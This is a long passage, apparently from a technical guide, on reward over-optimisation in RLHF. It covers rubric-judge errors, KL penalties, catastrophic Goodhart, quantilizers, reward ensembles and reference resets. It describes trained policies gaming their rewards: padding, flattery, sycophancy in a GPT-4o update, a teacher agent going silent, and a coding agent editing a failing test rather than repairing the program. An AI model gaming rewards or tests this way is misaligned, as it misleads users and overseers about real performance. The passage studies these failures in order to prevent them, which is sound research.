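A policy trained on rubrics can exploit grading mistakes or omissions in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the two with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of them used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. All four runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01.

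To find judge errors, the researchers had the panel mark the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. To find gaps in the rubric, they had judges who couldn't see it compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's.

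| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected | Growth in response length | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
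| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The rise in rejected credits is more informative than their level. Even if a policy stopped changing, some of its responses would earn new credits by chance, and many of those would be marking errors.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made similar kinds. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36 percent of cases), when it implied something without stating it (35 percent), or when it covered the right topic but did not make the specific claim (29 percent). Developers can reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

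In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent by step 200 and back to 27.7 percent by step 450. The run lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper says 25 percent, but its table of scores gives 19). The reward from GPT-4o-mini peaked at or near the end of the run, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

Using a better judge did not make up for the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded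 content that a response included, and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a policy can meet more criteria by adding claims, some of which will be false.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it would not have exposed this problem. The same run raised the model's HealthBench score from 21 to about 31 percent, but judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the trained model's responses to those questions slightly worse overall than the starting model's. At least one independent judge should therefore compare whole responses without the rubric.

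GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel members when measured against human experts' marks, so some of its disagreements with the panel may not be its own errors. When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to penalise padding and count false claims, which probably favoured the starting model's shorter answers. The direction of the result is plausible, but human readers might have judged the longer answers less harshly.

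Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much removing the rubric lowered the probability of those responses. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal could avoid many calls to expensive judges, but it can't detect gaps in the rubric, because the rubric defines its target.

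### Fresh human comparisons

People should compare a checkpoint's responses with the SFT model's on prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model saw in training. They should see the responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each comparison costs a dollar or more, so developers can rarely test every checkpoint this way. A sensible way to save money is to use judge models throughout the run and people only for a few checkpoints near the peak of the judges' scores.

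Small samples are a common source of wrong decisions. For a win rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 comparisons, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

New raters given the same instructions will probably share the original raters' biases. For medical or legal advice, a small number of comparisons by experts with time to check facts may be more useful than many quick ones.

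### Reading samples

Careful reading takes the most effort per response, because someone who knows the task and the reward has to do it. But it is the only one of these checks that can easily find a problem nobody thought to test for. If 5 percent of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The highest-scoring responses are also worth reading, because exploits are likely to be more common there.

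Reading early and late responses to the same prompts side by side helps distinguish exploitation from improvement. Self-praise in a late response may look fine until the reader notices that the early responses had none. Wang and colleagues tested this with an AI agent that read training logs without being told which feature earned the bonus. By comparing early and late checkpoints, the agent found the exploitation in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed it in three of the six runs, whether or not they were given the scores.

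When developers reading a model's outputs suspect that the reward favours a particular feature, they can easily check by comparing the rewards for outputs with and without it, which requires no further training. No evaluation or training metric had flagged the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's model, for example. Users had complained about the model's overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed the metaphors asked for them to be included in the investigation. OpenAI later compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words.

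### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed most of the checks OpenAI used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

The offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to test, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it, although its researchers were working on related problems.

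OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests were also less independent of the new reward than they seemed, because they included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the reward used. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would therefore do well on them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

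The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. For someone judging a training run, the most useful change is that a tester's vague complaint can now stop a release. Such a complaint should at least lead to a specific test before anyone overrules it.

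### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose a team trains a policy against a Bradley-Terry reward model and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. People compare 400 responses from each checkpoint with the SFT model's. The numbers are invented. The proxy score is the average gain in reward over the SFT model, and the fourth column gives the win rate that gain implies.

| Step | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Win rate implied by the proxy | Human win rate |
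|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.9 | 71% | 64% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.3 | 79% | 66% |
| 400 | 14 | 1.6 | 83% | 65% |
| 500 | 20 | 1.9 | 87% | 60% |
| 600 | 27 | 2.1 | 89% | 53% |

At step 400, the team has no good reason to stop, because a one-point drop is well within the margin of error. The six-point drop by step 500 is suspicious but could still be chance. By step 600, the win rate is 13 points below its peak, which is far too much for chance, and the team should stop. Waiting this long wastes some compute but doesn't affect the saved checkpoints, so stopping a little late usually does less harm than stopping too early.

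Step 200 is probably a better choice than step 300, even though step 300 has the highest human win rate. The team would need about 2,000 direct comparisons to confirm the two-point difference between them. Step 200 also has a much lower KL divergence, which puts a tighter limit on how common an exploit the raters missed could be. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses could make up at most 41 percent of responses at 5 nats, compared with 70 percent at 9.

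Before accepting the checkpoint from step 200, the team should read its responses beside the SFT model's and test anything that looks odd. If the checkpoint agrees with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model does, the team should fix the reward and train again, even though people preferred the checkpoint's responses 64 percent of the time.

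## Where staying close to the reference does not protect

A policy can stay close to its reference and still turn out badly, although the checkpoint with the lower KL divergence is usually the safer choice between two equally good ones. The reward may contain enormous errors, the reference may already have the fault that training amplifies, or a single decision may determine the outcome of a long task. The reference may also be a poor guide to what people would do, and a bug can make training optimize for the wrong behavior without making the text any less fluent.

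### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL budget limits how common an exploit can become, but not how much reward each exploit earns. If the reward model overrates a response by a million points, giving that response once in 10,000 times raises the average proxy reward by 100. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors defeat the penalty. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than t falls as t grows.

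A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as exp(−t), as t grows. The normal distribution is one example. The tail is heavy if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Financial returns are a standard example, because one extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

The proof starts from a reference whose proxy rewards have a heavy tail. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is any number. Leave everything else in its old proportions. The boosted responses each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

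(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ].

The factor c/t shrinks as the threshold rises. The logarithm grows, because the boosted responses were rarer to begin with, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product tends to zero. The table compares a heavy tail of 1/t³ with a light tail of exp(−t), both for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it after training | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
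|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Every row gains at least about 10 points of proxy reward, and c could just as well be 10,000, yet nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can't raise its average appreciably, so the policy is essentially no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The exact solution's normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum, however large the penalty coefficient is.

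The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training still has to find one. In the second row, only one in a billion of the reference's responses is above the threshold, so an ordinary training run would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also state a contrary theorem. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. The exact solution shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β), and if the two quantities are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of the true reward. The policy improves as much as it would with a perfect reward model. (Exponential tails are a borderline case, since a small enough β can again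 leave the objective without a maximum.)

Kwa and colleagues say the assumption that errors are independent of quality seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but affect only responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. Selecting for score can't push average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean, however high the threshold. They think some kind of dependence probably explains why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao's team.

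The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. Both models' scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. So did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens, while the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched adversarially for token strings that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about exp(−1340). Producing that string 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

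These results suggest light tails, but 16,000 samples give little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000, and a training run can draw millions of responses. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and targeted gibberish, but the most damaging exploits in the experiments with reasoning judges were fluent.

Bounding the reward removes the problem. If every response scores between 0 and 10, raising the average by one point means changing at least a tenth of the responses, which can't be done at a vanishing KL divergence. An LLM judge with a fixed scale already has this property. The bound has to apply to each response, because a policy could still reach a bound on the average through a few extreme scores. The drawback is that bounding can hide real differences between extreme outcomes. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards can get the same reward for a large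 loss as for a ruinous one.

GRPO's normalisation partly limits the effect of outlier rewards. In a group of 16 responses, the normalised score can't exceed about 3.9, however large the reward. But an extreme outlier also leaves the other 15 responses practically tied, so the policy learns almost nothing from the differences between them.

Another remedy is a different measure of distance. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 10 million as the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a budget on Rényi divergence, a family that includes the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, limits the possible gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. (Tails so heavy that the variance is infinite can defeat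 chi-squared too.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter policy a reward with artificially heavy tails. They raised each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, so the ranking of responses stayed the same. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it generally rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the Rényi penalties being stronger, because the coefficient was 1 throughout and Rényi divergence of the orders they used is never smaller than KL. They don't claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails.

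### Faults the reference already has

Heavy tails are a possible danger, but nearly every reference model already flatters or pads to some degree, and the penalty does little to stop training from amplifying such habits. Suppose the reference pads 30 percent of its answers, and the reward model scores padded answers 0.41 higher, as it would if raters preferred them 60 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has 58 times the reference's odds of padding, so it pads 96 percent of its answers. Its KL divergence from the reference is just 1 nat. If the reference had padded one in a million answers, the same reward and β would have raised padding to only 58 in a million.

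Reward models overrate features of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's and models' preferences on pairs of responses that isolate a single feature, such as verbosity. On average, the presence of these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

A penalty with β = 0.1 did not prevent the news summariser trained by Ziegler and colleagues from learning to copy. The original model began its summary with the article's first three words 10 percent of the time, and the trained model did so 78 percent of the time. That shift requires a divergence of at least 1.25 nats from the original model, for which the penalty subtracts about 0.12 points of reward. Copying improved accuracy, with 29 of 30 summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but they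 were not told to penalise copying.

The starting model made a large difference. An SFT model trained on human-written summaries copied the opening words about as often as the original, but after the same kind of reinforcement learning it copied them only 17 percent of the time. Its summaries were also accurate less often, in 20 of 30 cases.

A common fault can also reinforce itself. Moya and colleagues show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers. As that share grows, training reinforces them more strongly, unless training on correct answers counteracts this. The faults most worth fixing are therefore the ones the model repeats across many prompts. In toy multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed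 by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend checking whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across prompts. Flattery and padding fit that description because a model can use them on almost any prompt.

### Long tasks that turn on a few decisions

A policy can also change an outcome completely by changing very little of its behavior. For example, a coding agent that writes 10,000 tokens might reach one point where it can either repair the program or edit the test that the program fails. If the reference edits the test 1 percent of the time, an agent that always edits it, and otherwise acts like the reference, has a KL divergence from the reference of 4.6 nats, or less than 0.0005 nats per token. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. Nothing the agent does after the edit adds to the penalty, because the reference would continue the same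 way after making the same edit.

A harmless change of phrasing that averages 0.01 nats per token would add 100 nats over the same task. The total KL divergence can therefore be large when nothing important has changed, and the decisive change can be too small a part of the total to notice.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the one-off penalty experimentally. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

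An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. When the coefficient was small, a strategy could earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and when it was large enough to prevent that, the agent never started to learn. The experiment therefore used a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the sentiment classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies are also so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model was likely to continue the pattern of silence in the transcript, so further empty replies added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with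 moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89 percent with the 20-nat teacher.

Cohen and colleagues found that lengthening the conversations did not dilute the effect, even though the same budget then allows less divergence per token. Compared with shorter conversations, empty replies made up about the same share of the teacher's turns at 10 nats and a larger share at 20. The researchers advise developers to consider total divergence, because behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per token is low.

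Even the total doesn't show where the change occurred. For agents, listing the tokens with the largest log-ratios and reading what happened there is more useful. Penalising the situations an agent reaches, as Laidlaw's team did, can also catch a change that a penalty on single actions misses.

### A reference that only predicts people

Silence should have been a very unlikely strategy for a teacher. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the language model but further than that from the people the model learned to imitate. This is their judgment, not a measurement, and the web text that language models learn from does contain broken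 transcripts.

The gap is possible because the two divergences run in opposite directions. Training a model to predict people makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small, but together these do not limit KL(policy ‖ people). Suppose the model matches people except that it gives a 1 percent probability to an action they never take. KL(people ‖ model) is then only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has a penalty of zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

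A careful predictor has good reason to leave that 1 percent. A Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about how people behave and weights them by how well they fit what it has seen. One hypothesis is that people always behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then do something simple and strange, such as falling silent for good. No amount of past data can distinguish the two, but the second starts with less weight because it takes longer to describe. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight and the second takes 20 more bits, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. When the event occurs, a policy can adopt the strange behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats and continue it indefinitely.

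Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the reference that depends mainly on the length of a description of the event and the reward. The divergence doesn't depend on how safely the imitated people behaved or on how long the task is. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, which they prove happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving data.

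The theorem is most worrying if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward. No practical system performs Solomonoff induction, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues considered existing systems too weak to show the full failure. In the theorem, simplicity follows from maximising reward, but silence in their experiment was simple for a different reason. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with a modest KL divergence from the reference. Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, even when the reference is perfect.

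The proposed alternative replaces the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a teacher answers 95 percent of the time and stays silent 5 percent of the time, and under another, the teacher always answers. The pessimistic imitator then gives answering a probability of 95 percent and silence zero, and it asks a person for help the remaining 5 percent of the time.

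If the true description of people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is then at least as large as KL(policy ‖ people), so a limit on the first is at least as strict as the same limit on the second. If the policy gives any probability to an action that people would never take, its KL divergence from the imitator is infinite. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

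The guarantee holds with high probability, and requests for help become rarer over time. But when researchers proposed this kind of imitator, nobody knew how to compute one for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might lack the hypothesis that matters. The method also limits how far an agent can improve on people.

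### Quantilizers

An older proposal keeps the imperfect reference and changes how the policy departs from it. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If harm is never negative, it follows that

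expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times the reference's, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a higher proxy reward.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL budget of that size would allow an exploit that starts at one in a million to reach 20 percent of responses, but the quantilizer keeps it to at most one in 100,000. In the three-response example, the top tenth consists of the good response and the exploit, so the quantilizer gives the good response 99 percent of the time. It earns a true reward of 1.95, compared with 0.44 for the best KL-penalised policy. However, this value of q happens to suit the example perfectly. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer would always give the exploit.

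A quantilizer does little about flattery, because it can still choose outputs with a fault that is common in the top tenth. Its guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes every decision separately. Over five decisions with q = 0.1, the multiplier can reach 10⁵. Applying one quantilizer to whole plans avoids this but requires ranking them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a class of multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm.

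*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee holds when the proxy overrates harmful actions. But if the proxy can also greatly underrate good ones, a quantilizer may discard the actions that made the reference acceptable, and pure imitation then gives a better guarantee.

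Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and a policy that maximised this score fell over. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the robot game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs only approximated quantilizers, by imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations, which may explain the discrepancy between the guarantee and the pinball result.

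### Fluent text with the wrong goal

All of these failures involve a reward that is roughly right, but Ziegler and colleagues once accidentally trained a policy on a reversed reward. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward for positive sentiment. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to produce text that would get the lowest ratings while still staying close to natural language.

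The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty kept the text fluent, as it usually does, which made the reversed reward more effective. For sentiment runs, they normally set a target divergence of 10 nats, which leaves plenty of room for text that a web-trained model already produces occasionally.

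The researchers were asleep during the overnight run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The labellers had been reading the output but had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, modelled on the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to halt the assembly line. A quick additional check before a run is to pass one clearly good and one clearly bad response through the full training code and confirm that an update makes the good one more likely.

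## Measures to add to the penalty or use in its place

To get a better policy at the same distance from the reference, developers have to change something other than the KL penalty. They can change the reward model, how training optimizes the reward, or the responses they label or show to users. Most of these measures can work alongside a penalty, and a few are meant to replace it.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons

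The most direct repair is to collect comparisons between the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Training against the flawed reward model makes its errors much easier to find. In the three-response example, the reference gives the exploit once in a thousand responses, so 1,000 comparisons between its responses would include about two exploits. The policy trained at β = 1 gives it 20 percent of the time, so the same number of comparisons between that policy's responses would include about 400.

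Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and compared the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. Much smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against them with a very light penalty. Over-optimization shrank from round to round and gold scores rose. In most setups the gains faded after three rounds, and all setups still had a little over-optimization after the fourth.

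Pooling the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Presumably the reward model learns about exploits from the new comparisons, while the old ones keep it accurate on ordinary text. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was most reliable, although it discards the earlier policy training. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

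A round of this size costs at least $1,000 in labels, at a dollar or more per human comparison, plus a new reward model and another policy run. It is worth the money when people's preference for the policy has started to fall while the proxy reward still rises. New labels won't correct biases that the raters share.

### Using several reward models

An older idea is to train several reward models and distrust responses they score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

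Suppose five reward models score an exploit at 9, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and all of them score a good response close to 2. The exploit's mean is 2.4, so averaging ranks it above the good response. Its minimum is 0.5, and its mean minus λ times the variance is −3.1 with λ = 0.5, so both pessimistic scores rank it below the good response.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, selection by the pessimistic scores showed no over-optimization at up to 12,500 samples, while selection by the mean score did. With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, β = 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

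Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles that also varied the pretraining were more robust.

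Even those ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. The ensemble members had learned these preferences from the same comparisons, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Taking the minimum score across reward models also requires putting the scores on a common scale. Otherwise the lowest score may come from whichever model adds the lowest constant for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

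Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. This is practical when the reward models are small compared with the policy, and the ensemble is most useful when exploits look erratic. Most teams cannot pretrain five models from scratch, but reward models built on base models from different families should provide some of the same variety.

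### Bounding the reward

Developers can also limit how much an extreme score is worth. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the score with

average of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and the average runs over several reference responses y_ref to the same prompt. The result is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the policy's response to a reference response. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises most steeply where the two responses are about equally good.

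In the three-response example, with the ordinary response as y_ref, the rewards become 0.5 for the ordinary response, 0.88 for the good one and 0.998 for the exploit. The good response's lead over the ordinary one falls from 2 to 0.38, and the exploit's lead over the good one falls from 4 to only 0.12. With the best β for each version of the reward, the expected true reward rises from 0.44 to about 1.68.

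The exploit still ranks first, and it would again become the most common response at a β below about 0.025. Bounding also does little about flattery or padding, which earn modest extra scores on many prompts. GRPO's normalisation can undo part of the effect by stretching small differences near the top of the scale. But the only extra cost is to generate and score a few reference responses per prompt, so bounding is worth trying whenever a reward model has no upper limit. (It also removes the problem of heavy-tailed errors.)

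### Correcting the reward for its worst plausible errors

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that a KL penalty doesn't correct the proxy reward, because the policy still optimizes the same wrong scores within the region the penalty allows. They therefore correct the scores and leave out the penalty.

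If the reward model's errors on all the responses to a prompt add up to at most δ points, the usual cautious approach is to maximise the policy's reward under the worst errors of that size. This amounts to subtracting δ times the probability of the policy's most common response, whatever that response scores. This pushes the policy to spread its probability over mediocre responses as well as good ones.

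Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same set of errors. The worst case is now a response that already scores well but should score δ points higher than it does, and that the policy rarely gives. The method therefore adds a bonus to responses that score well but are improbable. It estimates the bonus from the responses that GRPO already samples, so it adds almost no computation. The assumed error grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, so the divergence still determines the size of the correction even though it isn't penalised.

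They tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method and a separate reward model as the gold model:

| Method | Highest gold score during training |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse here than a single reward model, which tempers the earlier enthusiasm for them. But none of these runs had a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction works better than a penalty, or that ensembles are useless when combined with one. Policies could still get worse after their peak, so developers would still need to decide when to stop training.

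Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that minimising regret beats maximising the worst-case reward if the proxy ranks every response correctly. The proof doesn't cover exploits, which the proxy ranks too high. In the three-response example with δ = 8, their exact solution gives the exploit 75 percent of the time and the good response 25 percent. The correction takes little enough compute to try in a GRPO run that is losing good alternatives, but it seems prudent to keep a KL penalty as well until someone tests the correction on larger policies.

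### Resetting the reference

The remaining training-time measures change the optimization rather than the reward. One is a chi-squared penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues study two others in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both aim to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, even if that takes it far from the original model.

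The simpler one is to replace the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The best policy for the first round is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). Using that policy as the reference for the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, which gives ρ · exp(2r/β). After k rounds the best policy is proportional to

ρ · exp( k · r/β ),

which is the solution for a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k. In the three-response example, three rounds at β = 1.5 would end at the solution for β = 0.5, where 96 percent of responses are exploits.

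In practice, a training round stops short of the exact solution, so the result depends on the path the policy takes during training. Ackermann and colleagues tracked a policy with 1 billion parameters as it learned to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold model. Just after each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses. The next round therefore started from a policy whose responses were scored more accurately. This is why they trained for 200 steps per round, well after the reward had stopped rising.

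The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat the reference summaries, according to the gold model. The researchers tuned β for each method.

| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

According to the theory, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should match a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 after five rounds. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards at that point, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

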